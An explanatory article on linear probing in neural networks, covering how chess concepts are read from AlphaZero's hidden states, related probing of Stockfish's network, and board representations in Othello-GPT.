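# Reading concepts from a single hidden state: the evidence that neural networks encode concepts linearly

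## What it means to read a concept from a hidden state

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Such a network can play chess better than any person, but its moves come with no explanation. To turn a description of the board into a move, it computes hundreds of thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of these networks, want to know whether those numbers contain information a chess player would recognise, such as whether the king is in check or one side is a pawn ahead.

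In linear probing, a researcher records a network's intermediate numbers for many board positions and searches for one set of weights that turns them, by multiplication and addition, into the value of a concept. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, and recovered many human concepts at least in part. AlphaZero had never trained on a human game, so the match could not have come from imitation. It is harder to determine what such a match shows about the network. Board games are useful for studying this question because a short program can often compute the true value of a concept for any position.

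### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear step (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is the network's hidden state at that layer; many papers call these numbers activations. The hidden state differs from input to input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

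AlphaZero's input is an 8×8 grid with 119 numbers for each square. These numbers encode the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights, the side to move and a few counters. Each of the 20 layers that follow outputs 256 numbers per square, so the hidden state at any layer has 8×8×256 = 16,384 entries. Two final parts, called heads, turn the last hidden state into outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game. During play, a search procedure calls the network repeatedly to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without this search.

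Layers in AlphaZero do not rewrite the hidden state from scratch. Each one computes an adjustment and adds it to what is already there:

z(d+1) = z(d) + f(z(d)),

where z(d) is the hidden state at depth d and f is the computation of that layer. The running sum is the residual stream. Something that an early layer adds can therefore persist until a much later layer makes use of it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have the same structure, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write their hidden state at any layer as the encoded input plus everything that the layers so far have added. For AlphaZero the plain sum is a slight simplification. In a longer version of the chess study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, give the fuller formula, in which the network sets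 negative entries to zero after each addition and caps the rest at 15.

### Concepts, probes and scores

In this line of work, a concept is a function, fixed in advance, that assigns a number to every input. A standard example from chess is the bishop pair, where c = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and c = 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or a score for how freely each side's pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more.

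A linear probe predicts the concept from the hidden state h as

ĉ = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept the probe passes this sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result serves as the probability of "yes". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The prediction rises as h moves along that direction and stays the same as h moves at right angles to it. Only w and b change during fitting. The network itself stays exactly as it was.

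With 16,384 weights to adjust, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training positions. So researchers fit it on one set of positions and test it on a separate, held-out set. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. They also penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero and makes the probe sparse.

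For yes/no concepts the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. McGrath and colleagues balanced these concepts so that half the positions were "yes", then rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1; a probe that is right 90% of the time gets 0.8. For graded concepts they used the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a predictor that always answers with the average value c̄. Suppose that three test positions have pawn differences of −1, 0 and 1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The probe's squared errors add up to 0.5, the average's to 2, and r² is 0.75. On held-out positions r² can also fall below zero, when the probe does worse than the average would. No value between 0 and 1 marks the point where a concept becomes present, as McGrath and colleagues concede.

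A concept is a function of the input, so the input already determines its value. A network's layers can't add information about the board, only keep or lose it, but they can change how easy that information is to extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the raw file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe measures this kind of accessibility by testing how much of the concept can be recovered using only a weighted sum of the hidden state's values. The restriction matters because a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the concept from the raw board without any help from the network.

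Alain and Bengio named linear probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that the error of a probe for the image's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed, with almost no increases along the way. The practice is slightly older than the name. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The chess work follows more directly from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who let a user define a concept such as "striped" by collecting example images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of those images from the hidden states of random ones, and called the vector at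 right angles to the dividing plane a concept activation vector. They then measured whether a small step along this vector raised the network's score for "zebra", which begins to test what the concept does in the network as well as whether it can be read.

### What counts as a single hidden state

A "single" hidden state can refer to two different arrangements. In AlphaZero, the probe reads the whole layer for one board position, all 64 squares together. Since the input includes the seven preceding positions, this hidden state can also carry some information about how the present position arose. Each of the probe's weights applies to a particular square, so the probe can miss a concept that the network encodes on different squares in different positions. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable queen on whatever square the queen occupies. A sparse probe might keep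 weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss capturable queens that the network had marked elsewhere.

A transformer trained on written lists of moves instead receives a game as a sequence of tokens, the units into which the text is cut, and at every layer it holds a separate vector for each token. A probe reads one of these vectors, at one layer and one token. Probes of language models have the same form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines its probes on the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. The list of moves does not directly give the positions of the pieces. If a probe can read the board after move 20 from the vector at move 20, the network must have combined the earlier moves and brought the result to that token. It can do this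 through attention, which carries information from one token to another.

Both arrangements suit concepts whose value a single position determines. "The opponent threatens mate in one" is such a concept, even though it concerns the future, because the rules and the present board determine whether it is true. A plan, such as White bringing a knight to a strong square over the next four moves, spans a stretch of play, and two games can pass through the same position with different plans. A probe might still predict from one hidden state what tends to follow, but a single position doesn't determine which plan a player has formed, kept or abandoned, so the probe has no value to match. AlphaZero's network also retains no information from one move to the next apart from the earlier positions in its input.

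### Decodable, encoded, used

A concept is linearly decodable from a layer if a linear probe predicts it on held-out inputs better than stated baselines, such as a probe on the raw input. A good score is enough to support this claim about the hidden states and the probe.

Calling the concept linearly encoded is a stronger claim. It means that the network represents the concept itself, and not merely something correlated with it, along a fixed direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The bishop pair shows how a probe can mislead. A player starts with one bishop on each colour and can get a second on the same colour only by promoting a pawn to a bishop, which players rarely do. A bishop-pair probe would therefore score almost perfectly on a network that only counted bishops. Testing on held-out games would not reveal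 the difference, because those games also lack the positions that would distinguish counting bishops from representing the bishop pair. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their test sets can show that such a correlate generalises to new positions but not that it is the concept itself.

A network uses a concept if the concept has a causal effect on the output, so that changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly. A probe alone cannot show this, because researchers fit it after the network has been trained and the network never uses the probe's output. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed use, whereas McGrath and colleagues state that their method shows correlation, not causation. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by altering the hidden state while the network is running and observing how the output changes.

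### Two copies of one concept

Interventions can also mislead, as an example with two hidden units shows. Suppose both units always equal the concept, h1 = h2 = c, and the output is y = h1. The network uses the concept through h1, while h2 holds a second copy that does not affect the output.

Any probe whose two weights add up to 1 predicts c perfectly. Suppose a researcher now takes the probe's direction and removes it, by subtracting from the hidden state its component along w:

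h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

| Probe weights (w1, w2) | Prediction | Hidden state after removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | c | (0, c) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | c | (c, 0) | c |
| (½, ½) | c | (0, 0) | 0 |

With weights (0, 1), the removal deletes h2 and the output does not change. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the concept. With (½, ½), the removal deletes both copies and the output falls to zero. Swapping in the value c′ from another input leads to the same two conclusions, since the output stays at c when the swap is along (0, 1), but changes to c′ along with both units when it is along (½, ½).

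The fitting penalty, not the network, determines which of these probes a researcher gets. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights is the same for all three rows of the table, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If h2 had a slightly larger scale than h1, this penalty would favour h2, because a smaller weight would have the same effect. A penalty on squared sizes is 1 for either lopsided probe and ½ for the even split, so it selects the even split. This pattern is familiar in statistics. *lassopack* (2019), which describes regression software, notes that the absolute-size penalty (the lasso) typically keeps one variable from a correlated group, while the squared penalty (ridge) gives the group similar weights. *A Component Lasso* (2013) adds that the elastic net, a mixture of the two, gives identical variables equal weights. The AlphaZero probes used the absolute-size penalty, which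 doesn't harm their scores but makes their directions risky to use in removal experiments.

The even split correctly shows that the concept matters, but it wrongly suggests that the output depends on h2, because half of its direction lies along that unit, which does nothing.

Larger networks raise the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove the information was unused, since redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy with r² of 1.00, but when they overwrote the energy direction with the value from another state, the prediction hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01. They then added a new output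 that used the same frozen hidden states to predict how far the pendulum would swing, and the same edit gave a correlation of +0.97. Liao and Cao treat their positive results as lower bounds because overwriting one direction leaves parallel copies intact. The same caution applies to the result near zero, but the physics makes that result believable, because the pendulum's angle and speed fix its next state and a network that has both does not need the energy.

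The results are less clear in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, where Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. Depth is the number of brackets still open. On the harder tasks, a probe's predictions of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Even so, the models probably used depth, because interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the probed directions were used in computing where attention goes.

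## Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

Most of the networks in which researchers have found human concepts were trained on human data. Image classifiers learn categories that people chose, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so the concepts found in them may have come from the data. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, which let McGrath and colleagues test whether such concepts arise without them. They probed the network at every layer and at many points in its training. In a doctoral thesis on the same questions, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes their study as still the most comprehensive work of its kind on games.

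### The network and its training

The body of AlphaZero's network is a stack of 20 residual blocks, and McGrath and colleagues count each block as one layer. Each block applies two convolutions, which compute the new numbers for each square from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. Information therefore travels at most two squares per block, so the first block can't connect a rook on one edge of the board with a queen it attacks on the other.

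AlphaZero starts with random weights and trains by playing games against itself. At each move, a search explores possible continuations and produces better move probabilities than the network proposed. The policy head learns to predict the search's probabilities, and the value head learns to predict who won. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for 1 million steps of 4,096 positions each, and every 1,000 steps they switched to the latest network for generating games. The training procedure does not reward human-like play or human-like hidden states.

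The researchers switched off AlphaZero's search for the analysis, which made the system simpler to study. Search can find a threat by trying out moves, but with search off, a threat that appears in a hidden state is one the network detected in a single pass. The move the policy head rates highest is not always the one AlphaZero would play with search, although training brings the two closer.

### Concepts, positions and probes

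Stockfish 8 judges a position by adding up hand-written scores, and these supplied a ready-made vocabulary of chess concepts:

| Concept | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces each side has, weighted by type |
| Imbalance | Bonuses for particular combinations of pieces, above all the bishop pair |
| Mobility | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | Dangers to the king |
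| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| Space | Secure squares in the centre |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with a chance to promote |

Stockfish computes its scores once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blends the two according to how much material is left to get the total score. Version 8 was already old when the study began. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that McGrath and colleagues used it because it was AlphaZero's opponent in the matches that made AlphaZero famous, and they wanted their results to connect with Sadler and Regan's widely read book analysing those games.

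The 116 concepts the researchers wrote themselves mostly describe specific patterns, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to its king. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Linkpost: Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, welcomes the study but raises the concern that it will be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write programs that compute the concepts.

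The positions for the probes came from human games in the ChessBase archive. Only the probes were fitted to these positions, so AlphaZero itself still learned without human games. The scores, however, describe the network on the kinds of position people reach. Some yes/no concepts are rare, and balancing the data for them left as few as 50,363 training positions. McGrath and colleagues split the data by position rather than by game, so a test position can come from the same game as a training position. This overlap probably has little effect, because up to 100,000 training positions were drawn from 100,000 games, an average of at most one per game.

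For each concept c and each layer d, the probe's weights are those that minimise

average of (g(z(d)) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|,

where z(d) is the hidden state at layer d, g is the probe's prediction and the wᵢ are its weights. The second term is the penalty on absolute sizes, also called the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the probe may use all 16,384 numbers freely. As λ grows, more weights go to exactly zero, until the probe ignores the hidden state and predicts a constant. McGrath and colleagues set λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on positions left out of the fit.

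### How to read a what-when-where plot

They repeated the fit for every layer and for networks saved at successive points in training, and plotted the results for each concept as a surface. One horizontal axis shows the layer, the other shows the training step, and the height is the probe's score on test positions. They call this a what-when-where plot. The scores across layers at the end of training show where in the trained network a concept becomes readable, and the scores at one layer over the course of training show when the concept became readable there.

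Two edges of the surface serve as baselines. Layer 0 is the raw input. Some concepts, such as the difference in pawns, are easy to read there because the input has an entry for each type of piece on each square, and a weighted sum of these entries can count the pieces. At training step 0, the network has random weights, so it mixes the input but has learned nothing. Where the surface rises well above both edges, training has made the concept easier to read. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random labels as a third baseline, and these scored zero everywhere.

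Each point on the surface comes from a separate probe with its own weights. So a level stretch from block 10 to block 20 means the concept stays readable, though the direction in which a probe reads it may change from one block to the next.

### Concepts that rise, and concepts that fade

For many concepts, the probe's score is low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps, around 3% of the way through training. After that, it starts low at the input, rises steeply with depth and levels off, typically after block 10. Stockfish's total score follows this pattern. From block 10 and 64,000 steps onward, McGrath and colleagues could predict it with r² above 0.75, so the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of what a constant guess would give.

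The agreement is striking, since people wrote the program and the network had never seen it, but it is not very specific. The total score and AlphaZero's value head both estimate who is winning, and the hidden states of any strong player should correlate with any competent estimate of that. Narrower concepts are more informative. One is whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move if given the chance, and its score keeps rising through all 20 blocks. Detecting this threat requires working out what the other side could do, so McGrath and colleagues argue that the network encodes at least some one-step planning. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses the bishop pair as its example of a what-when-where plot, with the clearest readings very late in training and in the middle to late layers.

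Other concepts become less readable after a peak, either during training or across layers. Stockfish's threats score becomes easier to read as AlphaZero improves, then harder as it improves further. Material becomes less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Imbalance can be read from early layers but not from the last one. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never become usefully readable. This may be because pawn weaknesses can occur on any file, while a sparse probe works best when the relevant information is in a few fixed places. These low scores are therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concepts.

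The fading is harder to interpret. The network may discard a quantity once it is no longer needed, or replace Stockfish's crude formula with a better one that the probe doesn't match. It may also keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Pálsson notes that McGrath and colleagues speculate about the cause without investigating it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) show that the last of these can happen. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though this became easier to read from the rebuilt position. The information must have passed through the 32 numbers, and a probe that was itself a small neural network could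 still find it there. AlphaZero uses far more numbers per position, so the same thing may not be happening in its later layers.

A similar decline appears in a quite different chess network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that probes for human concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but did worse in deeper ones. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts mostly describe the first half of AlphaZero's network. The later blocks may be choosing moves, or computing things not on the list.

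### Twelve positions with a queen to lose

A probe's mistakes can be as informative as its score. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score, at block 10 of the fully trained network, made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. According to the long version of the study, this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they hadn't searched for one that gave a neat example.

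Their explanation starts from how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search whenever pieces are being exchanged, and applies its evaluation function only after the captures have been played out. The function therefore doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to evaluate positions in which, for example, Black still has a queen but is about to lose it. A useful evaluation has to take that loss into account.

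If the hidden state already reflects the coming capture, a probe that reads Stockfish's score from it will score exactly these positions too high for White. McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis based on a dozen boards. They did not edit the hidden state to test whether the information about the queen raised the prediction. Still, the errors are hard to explain as noise, and they show how a probe can disagree with its target because the network represents something the target leaves out.

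### From concepts to the value head

None of this relates a concept to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. For that, McGrath and colleagues ran a separate regression that leaves out the hidden state. They computed a list of concepts c directly from the board and used it to predict the output of the value head:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and is also the last step in AlphaZero's value head. The researchers fitted the weights by minimising the absolute error over 100,000 positions, because they had found that minimising squared error gave piece values that were systematically too low.

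In the simplest version, c holds only the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns. For example, if the pawn's weight were 0.2 and the queen's 1.8, the queen would be worth nine pawns. With b = 0, the predicted value would then be 0.20 for a side one pawn up and 0.95 for a side one queen up. The usual values in chess books are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The values calculated from AlphaZero's weights approached these after 128,000 steps.

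A second version uses six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled so that their weights are comparable. At the start of training, no weight differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space are significant by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000 steps on, about when probes begin to read these concepts well. These results are averages over three training runs with different random starts.

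Imbalance has a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon falls back to about zero. This fits the probing result, since imbalance can no longer be read from the last layer, which is the value head's only input. Material strongly predicts the value head's output in the regression, yet in a well-trained network it becomes harder to read from the later layers. Both findings can be true, because the value head may depend on something closely related to material, such as material adjusted for what is about to be captured. That quantity would predict the outcome better than material does, but it would predict Stockfish's material score less well.

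The regression cannot show what the value head depends on, because it relates two quantities computed from the same board and leaves out the steps between them. Suppose a network scored positions only by how many squares the pieces can reach. In the middle of an empty board, a queen has 27 moves, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8. Regressing that network's output on piece counts would rank the pieces much as a textbook does, even though the network never counted material. Adding a good probe for material would not solve this problem, because the probe might be reading a copy of the information that has no effect on the output.

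### What changed in AlphaZero's play

The timing of these changes can be compared with how AlphaZero played. McGrath and colleagues had versions from four points in training play each other, 100 games per pairing. The 32,000-step version won every game against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once, and the 128,000-step version beat that version 52 times and lost 8 times. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, analysed the games before seeing the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of material and lost because of bad exchanges, while the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp. He thought the network improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and that by 128,000 it had become much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

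Kramnik's order, material first and king safety later, agrees with the value regression, and so does the network's opening play. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves. It then shifts to the popular moves 1. e4 and 1. d4 within about 30,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may by then have the concepts it needs to recognise a good opening. The timing fits this explanation, but so much improves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps that timing alone can't show whether one improvement caused another.

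AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, whereas human players' choice has widened over the centuries. The earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly begin with 1. e4, while AlphaZero started by trying every move. The entropy of the first move, which measures how spread out the choice is, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for humans and fell from 4.32 to 2.86 bits for AlphaZero. Separate training runs also settled on different openings. Against the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening for White, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence (3...Nf6), while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred 3...a6. Experts now consider the two replies about equally good. Even if these networks share a set of concepts, they can evidently assign very different probabilities to the same moves.

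### Looking for concepts without naming them first

A probe can only find what someone has thought to define. To get beyond the list, McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for recurring patterns in the hidden states without being told what they mean. For one block, stack the 256 numbers for every square of many positions into the rows of a large matrix Z, and then search for two smaller matrices with

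Z ≈ A·F, where no entry of A or F is negative.

Each row of F is a pattern of 256 numbers, called a factor, and each row of A gives the amount of each factor present on one square. The restriction to non-negative entries suits AlphaZero, whose hidden states contain no negative numbers at the end of a block. It also prevents factors from cancelling each other, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Plotting the amounts in A on the board shows where each factor is active.

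The factorisation gave 36 factors for each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in total. According to Pálsson, some had a clear meaning. One group tracked the moves available to a piece, and another factor counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a given square. These look like steps in a calculation, and are smaller and more local than the concepts in a chess book. Most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. In those layers, many of the human concepts also stop getting easier to read from the network or start getting harder to read. Later researchers have kept looking for AlphaZero's own concepts with other methods.

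### The limits that McGrath and colleagues set out

As described above, probes show only correlation, and sparse probes can miss concepts spread over many squares. McGrath and colleagues also discuss how hard it is to rule out a confounder, a quantity that correlates with the concept and produces the same score.

The obvious remedy, changing only the concept, is difficult in chess, as McGrath and colleagues show with the example of a pinned queen. A queen is pinned when moving it off a line would expose its own king to attack. Undoing the pin requires moving the king, the queen or the attacking piece, or putting another piece in between, and any of these also changes mobility, king safety or the available captures. If AlphaZero evaluates the changed position differently, the reason may be the pin or any of the other changes.

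Editing the hidden state avoids the need for a legal position. But deleting the pin from the hidden state and leaving the rest intact creates a state that no chess position would produce, so a researcher may learn little from the network's response about how it normally handles pins. A bishop pair is easier to change, though removing a bishop also changes the material balance.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights, so other researchers can't run such experiments on the same network, and some have tested the approach on networks they could obtain or train. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested it on an AlphaZero-style player of the board game Hex, and Pálsson and Björnsson tested it on Stockfish.

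### A check on a second engine

Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network in version 12 but kept the old function as an option for several versions, so researchers can compare the two on the same position. The network is small and fast enough to evaluate every position in Stockfish's search. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the first such network learned to predict the score the old evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. AlphaZero taught itself without such a target, so agreement with the old concepts would be far less surprising in Stockfish's network than in AlphaZero.

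Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the network of Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions. They fitted ridge probes to the input and the output of the first hidden layer. After that layer, the network splits into eight branches and uses one at a time, depending on how many pieces are left. The input baseline is especially important here because Stockfish's input already describes each piece's position relative to the king.

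Every concept became easier to read after the first hidden layer, though space barely improved. The largest proportional gain was for "winnable", a score that reduces an advantage in endings known to be hard to win. Its r² more than quadrupled. Material had the highest r², and threats and king safety had the lowest. These probes cover only the early part of the network, so later layers might compute king safety more explicitly.

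To see what mattered for the output, Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each evaluation from the classical concepts with a linear model and divided the credit by Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the amount by which adding it improves r², averaged over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. The most telling values were:

| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
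|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

They report that a weighted sum of all the classical concepts explains less than half of the variation in the network's output. This is hard to reconcile with the Shapley values, which should add up to the total r² but come to about 0.75 for the network once the five smaller concepts are included. Comparing the columns is safer than relying on either total. The clearest difference is in king safety, which counts for less than a quarter as much in the network as in the old function.

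Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. They found that the old function often overrated a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. They don't conclude that the network neglects the king. It seems to assess king safety in its own way, which the hand-written formula captures badly. A low score for "king safety" in AlphaZero's plots likewise applies only to Stockfish's formula, and a network that assesses king safety better than the formula could get one.

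Tests on the same positions showed that Stockfish's network could recognise forks, promotions and mating attacks without search. McGrath and colleagues had found similar abilities in AlphaZero. In the long version of their study, they suggested that these abilities came from learning to predict moves and results together. Stockfish's network doesn't learn move probabilities, so learning both can't be necessary. Its training targets may be enough, since a score taken after several moves of search already reflects the consequences of a fork.

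In their 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson then asked whether the concepts that probes read best are the ones that matter most to playing strength. They trained Stockfish's network from scratch several times, each time leaving out every position in which a particular concept was true, and had each version play 9,000 games against a normal one. Leaving out positions in which only one side has a queen lowered the network's rating by 31.6 Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength. The drop was 21.7 points for a bishop-pair advantage and 10.0 for a knight-pair advantage. For an arbitrary concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, it was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

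Across six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network correlated with these losses at 0.69, below the 0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level with so few concepts. The bishop pair and the knight pair also had nearly identical probe scores, although one was worth about twice as much as the other. Comparing probe accuracy between the normal and handicapped networks was a better guide to a concept's importance. For the queen and the bishop pair, accuracy was noticeably lower when the network had never trained on the concept, while for the less important concepts it was about the same.

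## Reading the board from networks that see only moves

AlphaZero's input gives the position of each piece. A network whose input is only a list of moves has to infer those positions, so reading the board from its hidden state is a harder test of whether networks form concepts that are not given directly in their input.

Early versions of this test used only a network's output. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes transformers trained on chess moves, each written as a starting square followed by a destination. A prompt can therefore stop after the starting square, and the predicted destination shows whether the network has kept track of the piece there. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined the hidden states instead, using the simpler game of Othello.

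### Othello and Othello-GPT

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then flips to the player's colour. In the notation Li and colleagues use, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and D5 starts out white. If Black opens at C5, D5 turns black. If White replies at C6, D5 turns white again. Neither move is played on D5, and the effect of each on that square depends on the discs already on the board. It is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, because discs are never removed, but harder to tell what colour each disc is.

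Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers for each token. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. It has 60 move tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Since the moves follow no strategy, the best the network can do is learn which moves are legal.

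It learned this almost perfectly. The move it rated highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The second network's error rate was only 0.02%.

A transformer with 8 layers can't track a whole game by updating a board after every move, as a programmer would, because a game can last 60 moves. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that it has to compute the boards after all the moves in parallel, in a fixed number of steps, and considers this much harder than it first appears.

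### A linear probe that failed

Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. For three labels, a linear probe computes three weighted sums and picks the label with the largest sum. Its lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4%, or about 13 wrong squares per board. The lowest error rate on an untrained network was 26.7%, so training the network had helped only a little.

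Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with an intermediate step that sets negative sums to zero. The error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, or about one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% error on the untrained network, so the probe could not have been working out the board from the moves by itself. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

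The linear probe recovered little about disc colour, even from the trained network. Averaged over a game, about 53% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the linear probe's error on the untrained network.

### Mine and yours

Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was doing some of the computation itself. While examining individual neurons, Nanda noticed several that were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player to move. The neuron also seemed to respond to an empty C0 (Nanda numbers the columns from 0). Together, these three conditions make C0 a legal move.

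This suggested that the network kept track of whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Nanda fitted one linear probe only on positions with Black to play and another on positions with White to play. Both worked, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. With the colour labels swapped, each probe could also read the positions the other was fitted on fairly well.

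Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then fitted a single linear probe for all moves, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and it reached 99.6% accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version of Othello-GPT and found almost the same contrast. The table gives each study's best accuracy at any layer, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

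| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Linear, untrained network | 73.3% | 37.0% | – |

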